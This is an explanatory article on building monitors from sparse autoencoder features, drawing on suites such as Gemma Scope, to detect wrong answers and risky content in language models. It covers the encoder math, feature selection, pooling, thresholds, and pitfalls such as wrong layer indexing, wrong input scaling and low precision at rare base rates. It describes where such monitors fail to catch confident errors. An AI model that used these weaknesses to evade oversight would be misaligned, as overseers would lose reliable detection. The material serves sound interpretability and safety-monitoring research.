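# Sparse autoencoder features as monitors of uncertainty and risk in language models

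## Hidden states, sparse features and three meanings of risk

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active features, taken from a dictionary that may hold tens of thousands. Many features match something a person can name, such as apostrophes, court cases or the Byzantine Empire. Researchers train SAEs mostly to study how large language models work, but some also use the features as monitors. They look for features that tend to be active when a model is unsure of its answer, gives a wrong one or is about to do something risky, then watch those features while the model runs. Much of this work relies on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its own Gemma models.

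The value of such a monitor depends on what it detects and whether a method that uses fewer resources detects it just as well. Neither question is easy to answer, partly because papers use "risk" to mean quite different things.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The vector passes through 32 layers in the Llama model and 42 in the Gemma model. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

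Each component of a layer reads a token's vector, computes an update and adds it back, so the vector is a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel that computes nothing itself but carries everything one layer passes to another. A hidden state is the value of the sum for one token after a given layer. The model converts the hidden state after the last layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and uses those probabilities to choose the next token.

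### Why one number rarely means one thing

There is little reason to expect any single number in a hidden state to rise whenever the model is unsure. Rotating the whole residual stream, and every layer's inputs and outputs to match, would change these numbers without changing the model's behavior, so in theory no individual coordinate should be special. In practice some do stand out, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the updates to each coordinate separately. Even so, a coordinate that stands out need not represent a single concept, because of superposition.

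Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks and artificial data. They trained a network to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four. At 90% it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition in full-sized language models is still a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

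*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example in which a hidden state of two numbers represents three features. Each feature is an arrow of length one in the plane, with 120 degrees between neighbours. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the hidden state is that feature's arrow. Measuring the state along all three arrows gives 1 for the active feature and −½ for each of the others, so setting negative readings to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the hidden state is the same as when none are active. Three features can therefore fit into two numbers as long as they seldom occur together, which is what "sparse" means here.

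The same arrows show why a single coordinate may not identify a feature. If one arrow points straight up, the other two point down and to either side. The vertical coordinate is 1 for the upward feature and −½ for each of the others, so that coordinate alone is not enough to tell those two apart.

### What a sparse autoencoder is for

An SAE is meant to find feature directions in a model's hidden states. It builds on sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a set of building blocks such that each item in a collection is a sum of only a few of them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied this problem in the 1990s using natural images. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the hidden states of small language models, using a network trained to reconstruct them accurately from few active features.

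One feature they found was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s". To judge many features at once, they had GPT-4 describe each one from the texts that activate it, then scored the description by how well it predicted the feature's activity on other texts. By that measure the features were far easier to interpret than the raw coordinates, though the advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the final one. A feature's label is therefore a guess, usually made by another model, about what the texts that activate it most have in common.

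### Three meanings of risk

In much of the literature, risk is the chance that the model's answer is wrong. Researchers label each answer by comparing it with an answer key or with a document that should support it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the first comparison correctness and the second grounding, and separates them because a summary can contain a true statement that the document doesn't support.

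Risk can also mean the harm that a request or an action could cause, as when a user asks for help with a poison or an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) is about to delete a customer's database. There is no answer key for this kind of risk, so someone has to judge the consequences, which depend on who is asking and what happens afterwards. Accuracy can increase the harm, since correct instructions for making a toxic gas are more dangerous than garbled ones.

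Some papers use "risk" to mean only that the text the model is reading is about something risky. A primer on SAEs by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, lists a language-model feature labeled "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia". Judging by the label, this feature would probably be active both on the warning on a bottle of cleaner and on a request for help in poisoning someone. Such a feature is useful for sorting documents by topic, but as a detector of harm it would raise false alarms on safety leaflets.

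Suppose a parent asks a model which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The text contains risk-related content, but the parent's purpose is harmless and the model's answer is probably right. A monitor that performs well on one kind of risk therefore needs to be tested on another before anyone relies on it for that purpose.

### Unsure is not the same as wrong

Being wrong and being unsure are easy to confuse. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions and point out that it has no ground truth. Most researchers therefore test uncertainty scores against a stand-in, correctness, which can be checked.

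Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, separate the two. They used MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge with four options per question. For each question they took the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters and computed the answer entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With natural logarithms, this is 0 when all the probability sits on one option and about 1.39 when the four are equally likely. A model that puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others scores about 0.17. They treated the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and set the middle half aside. Crossing this with right and wrong gives four cases, and a monitor that flags only high entropy fails in two of them:

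| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | No flag, and none needed | No flag: a missed error |
| **Unsure** | Flag: a false alarm | Flag: a caught error |

The missed errors are the worrying ones, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied them in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The study selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently under a direct prompt, then reworded the prompts without changing their meaning to elicit wrong answers. Depending on the setting, 9% to 43% of these errors came with high certainty. Lack of knowledge cannot explain them, because the model had already answered the same questions correctly. Some methods that reduce errors well on average did disproportionately badly on these high-certainty errors.

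Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree does not always reveal errors. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a maths question on which a small Qwen model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only one case, but it shows why researchers monitor hidden states, which they hope carry signs of trouble that the output does not.

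### Scoring a monitor

A monitor gives each answer, request or action a score and flags those that score above a threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case, say a wrong answer, scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At a given threshold, precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that are flagged.

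An experiment by Patel and colleagues has the numbers to make this concrete. They trained a classifier on three SAE features from layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B to estimate the chance that an answer is right, and withheld answers that fell below a threshold. Without any monitor the model got 61.91% of 7,021 held-out questions right, which leaves about 2,674 errors. If each withheld answer counts as a flag, their counts work out as follows:

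| Flag if estimated chance of being right is below | Answers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 728 | 73% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 3,312 | 60% | 74% |
| 0.70 | 4,018 | 57% | 85% |

Flagging answers at random would have a precision of 38%, because 38% of the answers are wrong. At the 0.60 threshold, the monitor flags 74% of the wrong answers and about 31% of the right ones. If those two rates held for a model that errs only 2% of the time, the monitor would catch about 148 errors in 10,000 answers and raise about 3,000 false alarms. Its precision would be below 5%, but its AUROC would not change. Evaluations of monitors for rare events, including most harmful actions, should therefore report precision at a realistic base rate.

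### The baselines to beat

Answer entropy is the obvious baseline because it needs no training or labels, and on multiple-choice questions it can be computed from the model's normal run with almost no extra compute. In the Llama experiment, the three SAE features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, while answer entropy alone reached 0.805. However, the features are available a little over halfway through the network, whereas entropy requires the full pass. Entropy also takes more compute for free-form answers, because the usual method is to sample several answers and group them by meaning.

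The other competing method is a dense probe, a simple classifier such as logistic regression that researchers train directly on the hidden state with labelled examples. Peng and colleagues argue that it is hard to beat because an SAE learns to reconstruct the hidden state, and the reconstruction holds strictly less information than the original. This is sound as an argument about what information is present, but Liang and colleagues distinguish that from the information a particular classifier can use. A sparse version of the hidden state cannot add information, but it might make a signal easier for a simple classifier to pick up, especially when labels are scarce, and only experiments can show whether it does.

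*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a small, discouraging experiment on an SAE with 24,576 features at layer 6 of GPT-2, an early and small language model. Only 307 features correlated significantly with whether answers were correct. No single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained 35% or more. The comparison favoured the probes, which combine hundreds of numbers, whereas each feature was tested alone. In addition, the best layer for probing GPT-2 was layer 11, for which no ready-made SAE was available. Still, the result suggests that a monitor built on one labelled feature will probably miss most of the signal.

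Adding hidden states to the model's own outputs also improves predictions of correctness only modestly. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness, adding inputs in stages. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a classifier that used only the meanings of sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and adding hidden states to 0.908. On MMLU, the three AUROCs were 0.796, 0.803 and 0.807. Hidden states helped most on confident errors, though, where entropy performs worst.

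### Five kinds of test

Researchers have tested sparse features as monitors in several ways, and these test designs are not interchangeable. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, from "the hidden state carries this information" to a faithful account of the model's computation. They warn that evidence for one level does not establish the others.

Controlled experiments vary what a model knows or how sure it is, and sometimes suppress or steer a feature. They can show whether a feature responds to uncertainty and whether the model's behaviour depends on that feature. Held-out detection tests measure whether a monitor fitted on some answers finds the errors in others, including answers from a different source. Applied studies of tool calls, financial documents and production traffic show whether a signal still works outside benchmarks, provided it is clear which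 kind of risk the labels record. Comparisons with entropy, dense probes and other simple monitors show whether the SAE is worth the extra effort. Other tests check whether a feature's label is accurate and whether a second SAE trained on the same model would contain the same feature.

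## How sparse features are extracted from a fixed layer

Most monitors in these tests follow the same procedure, though they detect different things. Researchers run the language model on some text and copy each token's hidden state at one chosen layer. An SAE encodes each hidden state as a list of feature activations, and the monitor keeps only a few of those features. It pools their activations over the tokens, so an answer of any length becomes a list of fixed length. A small classifier converts that list into a score, and the last step is to choose the score threshold for flagging.

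The language model and the SAE stay frozen. Only the retained features, the classifier and the final threshold depend on the kind of risk, so one public SAE can serve many monitors. Several steps in the procedure can go wrong without producing an error message.

### Running the model and capturing the hidden state

The hidden state of a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so it is the same whether the model reads the token in a finished text or has just generated it. A classifier trained on finished texts can therefore run while the model writes. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, use this property in TopicScope, a system that labels the topic of every token in a response. They trained it on conversations written by a different model and ran it on responses from two small Gemma 3 models. The classifier still had to handle unfamiliar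 text, because hidden states are the same only when the text is the same, and Gemma's responses averaged about 1,240 tokens, against 820 in the training conversations.

A hidden state is identified by its layer and the point within that layer where it is read, and an SAE trained at one point gives meaningless features at another. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs trained at three points in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward network, and the residual stream after both. Google's file names for the Gemma 3 suite label these points "attn_out", "mlp_out" and "resid_post". Most monitors use the residual stream.

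Layer numbering can also cause mistakes. Gemma Scope counts layers from 0, but a standard software library returns a list of hidden states whose entry 0 is the token's vector before any layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) notes that the residual stream after layer ℓ is therefore entry ℓ + 1. Using entry 20 for layer 20 gives the output of layer 19. That vector has the right length, so the code still runs, but the features are somewhat wrong. Other SAEs use the residual stream before layer ℓ, which is entry ℓ.

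Some tokens should be left out. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs without the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, or the padding that makes texts in a batch equally long, so the SAEs never learned to represent them. A monitor that uses only the last token needs the last real one, because the final position may hold padding. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) does this in its classification tests on Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction error also varies with token position. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, it is close to zero on the first few tokens, rises quickly and then levels off, so features represent the hidden state less faithfully deep inside a long answer than at the start of a prompt.

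### From hidden state to features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the hidden state x by a matrix E, which has one row per feature, and adds a bias b for each feature:

z = Ex + b

The numbers in z are the pre-activations. Each one measures how far the hidden state points in the direction of that feature's row, shifted by the bias. Gemma Scope then applies a rule called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ:

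fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and fᵢ = 0 otherwise

Most features fall below their thresholds on any given token, so the list is sparse. The older ReLU rule sets only negative values to zero, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0 for every feature. A third rule, top-K, keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero, so every token has the same number of active features. With JumpReLU, that number varies from token to token.

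The decoder multiplies the features by a second matrix D, which has one column per feature, and adds a bias c:

x̂ = Df + c

The result x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden state. A feature's encoder row determines when it is active, and its decoder column is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The row and column start as copies of each other but may become different during training. Lieberum and colleagues kept every decoder column at length 1, so a feature with activation 1.5 adds a vector of length 1.5.

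The reconstruction error is x − x̂, the part of the hidden state that the active features fail to rebuild. Training tries to make this error small while using few features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. The researchers therefore approximated the gradient from hidden states whose pre-activations fall very close to a threshold. For the Gemma 3 suite, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed penalty per feature with a penalty that grows as the count moves away from a target, which makes it easier to obtain an SAE with a chosen L0 (*Gemma Scope 2*).

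### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, x = (1, 2), and an SAE has three features with these settings:

| | Encoder row | Bias | Threshold | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.8 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Feature 3 | (0.7, 0.7) | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6 |

Under JumpReLU, feature 1 falls below its threshold, so the feature values are 0, 1.5 and 0.6. Feature 3 is active because its threshold is lower, even though its pre-activation is only slightly higher than feature 1's.

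To rebuild the hidden state, let the decoder columns be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no bias. The reconstruction is 1.5 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 1.98). The error is (0.64, 0.02), and its squared length is 0.41. The other two rules give different results for the same hidden state:

| Rule | Features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0, 1.5, 0.6 | (0.36, 1.98) | 0.41 | 1.41 |
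| ReLU | 0.5, 1.5, 0.6 | (0.86, 1.98) | 0.02 | 1.52 |
| Strongest feature only | 0, 1.5, 0 | (0, 1.5) | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Plain ReLU rebuilds the hidden state best, but it leaves all three features active, including feature 1, which falls below this SAE's threshold. If feature 1 were labelled "medical advice", a monitor using plain ReLU would wrongly report medical content here. Keeping only the strongest feature drops feature 3, which might be the one that signals risk. Risk features need not be the strongest on a token, since an SAE is trained to reconstruct the hidden state, not to detect danger.

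The same penalty λ can also suppress a real feature. In this example, two features give the lowest loss only if λ is between 0.39 and 0.84. Above 0.84, one feature gives a lower loss than two, so training would favour settings that leave feature 3 inactive on hidden states like this one.

### What the reconstruction error hides

Researchers usually report reconstruction error either as the share of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average hidden state, or as how much worse the model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the real hidden state. Lieberum and colleagues found that the unexplained share was roughly the same at all three capture points, but that predictions worsened more for the residual stream. They suggest this is because later layers get all their input from the residual stream, so even small errors there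 spread.

A monitor doesn't put the reconstruction back into the model, so reconstruction error cannot change the model's answers. But if the signs of a wrong answer lie mostly in that error, a dense probe on the layer's activations could detect them, and no choice of features would.

### Choosing which features to retain

An SAE may have 16,384 features or a million, and a monitor typically keeps somewhere between one and a few thousand. Most selection rules need a single value per feature for each answer, such as the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. They then rank the features in different ways:

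| Rule | What it keeps | Needs risk labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Features whose average differs most between two groups, relative to their spread | Yes |
| F-statistic | The same, for any number of groups | Yes |
| Mutual information | Features whose value most reduces uncertainty about the label | Yes |
| Lasso | Features that keep a nonzero weight in a penalised classifier | Yes |
| Contribution to the output logits | Features that most raise or lower the model's score for a chosen token | No, but it needs a token to look at |
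| Summed activation | Features with the largest total over the training text | No |
| Per-token top-K | The K strongest features on each token | No |

Effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If one feature averages 2.0 on wrong answers and 1.5 on right ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its effect size is 1. A second feature that averages 10 on wrong answers and 9 on right ones, with a standard deviation of 5, has an effect size of 0.2. Ranking by the raw difference in averages would put the second feature first, although its values for right and wrong answers overlap almost completely.

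The F-statistic compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups. With two groups, it ranks features the same way as absolute effect size, so it is only worth using with three or more. Mallagundla and Patel use it to separate seven topics, and find that both of their label-based rules do clearly better than summed activation on the larger of their two models.

Mutual information can find features that both of these measures miss. For example, a feature might be moderately active on every right answer but either inactive or very active on wrong ones. Its average could be the same for both groups even though its values separate them. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual information in RAGLens, a detector for answers that go beyond their source documents. The method sorts each feature's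 values into bins and uses the bins to estimate how many bits of information the feature gives about the label.

These rules score each feature separately, so they may select near-duplicates. Lasso instead fits one classifier on all the features, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights that pushes most weights to exactly zero. If two features are active on nearly the same answers, lasso tends to keep one of them, and the choice can be close to arbitrary, so a feature it drops may still be informative. Anthropic researchers, writing on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, chose the penalty strength using separate validation data.

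Contribution to the output logits is a different kind of rule because it measures a feature's influence on the model's output without using risk labels. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability. To estimate a feature's contribution, researchers multiply its activation by the slope of the logit along the feature's decoder direction. In the worked example, suppose that slope is 0.1 for feature 2 and 2 for feature 3. Their contributions are 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so feature 3 contributes eight times as much despite its weaker activation. This estimates how much suppressing the feature would lower the logit, and it is accurate only if the later layers respond roughly in proportion.

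A variant that needs less compute skips the slope and multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens*, applied it to a logic puzzle whose correct next word was "silent". At layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, one of the most active features pushed the output towards "silent", "silence" and "quiet". This helps to explain the model's output, but the feature pushes towards "silent" whether or not that answer is right, so the features that reveal errors may be quite different from those that drive answers.

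Per-token top-K can keep a rare feature on the one token where it is strong, even if a fixed list would never include that feature. But it can drop a weak feature that matters, as the worked example shows, and it gives the classifier a much wider input because the selected features change from token to token. In TopicScope, the fixed lists have 1,500 entries in total across ten layers, while the per-token version has about 54,000.

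### Why selection needs its own data

With thousands of candidates, some features will seem to predict errors by chance. Suppose all 16,384 features were independent random noise, unrelated to errors. On 100 wrong and 100 right answers, each feature's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best would reach about 0.66. A researcher who picked that feature and reported its score on the same 200 answers would have a monitor that looked modestly useful, but on new answers its AUROC would fall back to about 0.5.

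Test results can still be biased if the researcher chose the features using the test answers, even when the classifier was trained on separate data. In cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly hold out a different part of the data, they therefore have to select the features again in each round, using only that round's training data. Mallagundla and Patel split 10,000 conversations into 7,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing, and fitted their fixed lists of features on the training conversations only.

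Rules that need no labels are less prone to this kind of luck, but they can still miss features if they are applied to too little text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal recorded every feature that made the top 64 on some calibration text, then checked new text for features outside that pool. For Llama-3-8B, a pool based on 280,000 tokens was incomplete for about 25% of new inputs, compared with 0.3% for a pool based on 2.24 million tokens. A small sample might well miss a feature that signals a rare kind of risk.

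### Pooling over tokens

The order of encoding and pooling can determine whether a feature appears. For example, a feature might have a threshold of 0.8 and pre-activations of 1.2 and 0 on the two tokens of an answer. Encoding each token first gives activations of 1.2 and 0, which average to 0.6. Averaging the hidden states first gives a pre-activation of 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the feature is 0. The threshold causes this difference, because the encoder's multiplication and bias give the same result in either order.

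The effect grows with length. If the feature is active on one token in a hundred and the other pre-activations are zero, averaging first shrinks 1.2 to 0.012, so the feature would register only if its threshold were tiny. Averaging first can also cause the opposite error, because a feature whose pre-activation is slightly above the threshold on most tokens will usually still be above it after averaging. A monitor that averages first will therefore tend to detect steady, widespread features more readily than brief ones.

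The clearest demonstration comes from robotics. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports tests that replaced hidden states with SAE reconstructions during runs of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. When the SAE encoded each token separately, the robot completed its task in 314 of 480 trials (65.4%). When the SAE encoded an average across tokens, the robot succeeded in 13 (2.7%). Some of that gap depends on how the researchers wrote the reconstruction back into the model. On three other models, the success rate with averaging rose from 0–3% to 73–100% when the researchers added the SAE's change to the original hidden states instead of replacing them. A monitor writes nothing back, so these results are only indirect evidence about monitoring, but they suggest that an averaged hidden state is a poor input for an SAE trained on single tokens.

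Averaging hidden states before encoding them is correct when the SAE was trained on averages, because an SAE should get the same kind of input it was trained on. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains SAEs on the mean hidden state of a passage, so that one set of features describes the whole passage.

Once the tokens are encoded separately, there are several ways to combine them. In the two-token example, the average is 0.6 and the maximum and the sum are both 1.2, but a monitor that uses only the last token gets 0. Xiong and colleagues choose the maximum and give a mathematical argument for it. They assume that a feature is active on each token with a small probability, p₁ in unsupported answers and p₀ in supported ones, independently of the other tokens. For an answer of T tokens, the maximum then carries about this many bits of information about the label:

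π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2) × T(p₁ − p₀)² / p̄

Here π is the share of unsupported answers and p̄ is the average of the two probabilities. Suppose half the answers are unsupported, every answer has 100 tokens, and the feature is active on 0.15% of tokens in unsupported answers and 0.05% in supported ones. The formula gives 0.018 bits of the 1 bit needed to determine the label. Even a feature that is three times as common in unsupported answers is nearly useless alone, which is one reason to combine many features. The assumption that activations are independent across tokens is doubtful for real text, where a feature active on one token is often active on the next.

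*Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE features to search documents, finds that summing a feature's activations over tokens works slightly but consistently better than taking the maximum, probably because the sum counts repeated weak activations. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also sums over tokens, but then replaces each total with 1 if it exceeds 1 and with 0 otherwise. On tasks such as spotting harmful prompts, this did about as well as keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features per token, and took less computation.

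Both the sum and the maximum tend to rise with the length of the text. If a model's wrong answers are longer than its right ones, a monitor could score well by detecting length, and would then fail on a task where right and wrong answers are equally long. Comparing the monitor with a classifier that uses only the token count would test for this.

### Classifying and setting the threshold

The classifier is often logistic regression, which multiplies each pooled feature by a weight, adds the results and a bias, and converts the total to a probability. Suppose a monitor uses only feature 3 from the worked example, with a weight of 4 and a bias of −2. The feature's activation of 0.6 gives 4 × 0.6 − 2 = 0.4, or a probability of 60%. If the wrong activation rule had set the feature to zero, the total would be −2 and the probability 12%. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor would flag only the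 first case.

RAGLens uses a more flexible classifier that learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. A feature can raise the risk score at moderate strength but have no effect on it at high strength, and a person can still see how much each feature contributed. TopicScope labels every token, so it skips pooling and uses small networks that also take earlier tokens into account.

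The monitor's flag threshold is separate from the JumpReLU thresholds, which come with the SAE and stay fixed. A common way to set it is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and find the score that gives that rate on validation data. With 1,000 harmless validation cases and a target of 1%, only ten cases fall above the threshold, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A strict target therefore needs a lot of harmless data. Choosing either the threshold or the features on the test set would make the monitor look better than it is.

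### Mismatches between the model and the SAE

People mostly use chat models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions, but most Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on base models, which only continue text. Lieberum and colleagues tested base-model SAEs on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Replacing hidden states with their reconstructions did little harm to the model's predictions, only slightly more than with SAEs trained on the chat model. The gap was larger in the share of variance left unexplained. They speculate that chat training mostly changes the strength of existing features but also adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. Monitoring with base-model SAEs therefore calls for caution, since they could lack a new feature related to refusals or risky requests.

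McDougall and colleagues reduced this problem for Gemma 3 by further training the base-model SAEs on the chat models' own responses. The two versions have similar names, so it is easy to load the wrong one. Even the model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs for the 4-billion-parameter chat model describes one folder as holding SAEs for the 270-million-parameter base model.

Input scaling is another common source of error. The size of hidden states varies widely between layers, so Lieberum and colleagues divided them by a constant during training, then built the constant into the SAE's biases and thresholds so that users can feed in raw hidden states. With the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, users must scale the input themselves. In the worked example, halving the hidden state to (0.5, 1) gives pre-activations of 0, 0.5 and −0.45, and no feature is active. Doubling it to (2, 4) gives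 1.5, 3.5 and 2.7, and all three features are active. Numerical precision seems to matter little. Lieberum and colleagues found a negligible difference when they ran the models and SAEs with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

It can be hard to notice when an SAE is evaluated with a different activation rule from the one it was trained with. To compare three models at the same sparsity, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the 64 strongest features on every token, although their SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma were trained with ReLU and the one for Llama-3-8B with the top 192 features. They state that this was a choice made for the evaluation, and they also tested other values. The number of features kept affects how much test data their method needs before its guarantee about the model's error becomes informative. For Llama, it needed about 774,000 samples with 16 features and about 1,000 with 128.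 Their results therefore describe each SAE combined with the imposed rule, and an SAE might do better with the rule it was trained with.

Different papers can apply different activation rules to the same SAEs. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes the Llama Scope SAEs as top-K and uses K = 50, while *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* applies them with published JumpReLU thresholds. A feature's activations may differ between the two studies, so a flag threshold from one cannot safely be reused with the other.

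Comparing the average number of active features with the published figure catches many of these mistakes. Gemma Scope includes this figure in each SAE's name, such as 114 for a widely used one at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. If the average on ordinary text is 5 or 2,000 instead, the layer, the scaling or the rule is probably wrong. An unusually large reconstruction error is also a warning sign.

### Why a monitor needs only a few encoder rows

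Under JumpReLU, a feature's activation depends only on the hidden state and the feature's own encoder row, bias and threshold, so researchers can delete the rest of the encoder once they have chosen which features to keep. They can also delete the decoder, which is needed only to reconstruct the hidden state or to steer the model.

Storing only the features a monitor uses saves a lot of memory. The encoder of a 131,072-feature SAE for Gemma-2-9B takes up about 0.9 gigabytes. A monitor with three features needs three encoder rows of 3,584 numbers, three biases and three thresholds, which take up about 21 kilobytes at the same precision. TopicScope keeps 1,500 features for Gemma 3 1B, whose hidden states have 1,152 numbers. Each feature needs 1,152 weights, a bias and a threshold, so the total is 1.73 million values, compared with 378 million for the ten complete SAEs.

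This shortcut does not work for top-K SAEs or for per-token top-K selection. Whether a feature is among the K strongest depends on all the others, so the monitor has to compute every pre-activation on every token. Choosing which features to monitor also requires the full encoder, but only once, on the training data.

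## Choosing the layer, the dictionary size and the sparsity

Anyone who builds a monitor from public SAEs has to pick one first, and a single layer of a model may have a dozen or more. They differ in dictionary size (the number of features) and L0 (the average number of features active per token). The choice determines which features are available. If no feature in the SAE responds to a certain kind of risk, no selection rule will find one.

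### What the Gemma Scope suites contain

For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in L0. Coverage is uneven:

| Model | Every layer, all three capture points | Some layers, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16K and 65K features | 32K, 131K, 262K and 524K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
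| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16K and 131K | 32K, 65K, 262K and 524K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | None | 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | None | 16K and 131K at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

Here 16K means 16,384 features and 1M means 1,048,576. The L0 values are irregular because they depend on how each SAE responded to its sparsity penalty. For example, the public demo that Lieberum and colleagues link to uses layer 20 of the 2B model with 16K features and an L0 of 71.

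The Gemma 3 suite from McDougall and colleagues covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs with 16K and 256K features, each with a target L0 of 10 or 100. Four layers in each model, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through, have more residual-stream SAEs, with 16K, 64K, 256K or 1M features and a target L0 of 10, 50 or 150. In the 4-billion-parameter model these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Each SAE also has a version for the chat model, so a monitor for a Gemma 3 chatbot can use any layer, whereas only three layers of Gemma 2 9B have chat SAEs.

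Both teams measured how reconstruction changes with sparsity. At a fixed dictionary size, a higher L0 reduces reconstruction error and harms the model's predictions less when the reconstruction replaces the hidden state. A larger dictionary has the same effect at a fixed L0. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that neither change had much effect on how well a language model could interpret the features.

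The training method can matter a lot even when the dictionary size stays the same. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE with 16,384 features on another small model, the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. With 64 active features per token, a top-K SAE at layer 11 left a squared error equal to 13% of the squared length of the normalised hidden state, compared with 36% for an older ReLU design. Replacing the hidden state with the top-K reconstruction raised the model's average next-token loss by 0.10, roughly equivalent to giving the correct token 10% less probability.

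### What a larger dictionary changes

The average feature is active on a share of tokens equal to L0 divided by the dictionary size, so at a fixed L0 it is rarer in a larger dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of six sizes at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with the same sparsity penalty, and all had about 50 active features per token. The average feature was therefore active on about one token in 330 with 16,384 features and one in 10,500 with 524,288.

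In 1,000 labelled answers of 200 tokens each, the average feature in the smaller dictionary is active on about 610 of the 200,000 tokens, and the average feature in the larger one on about 19. A large dictionary may well contain a feature for a rare danger that a small one lacks, but the labelled data may hold too few examples for any selection rule to identify it.

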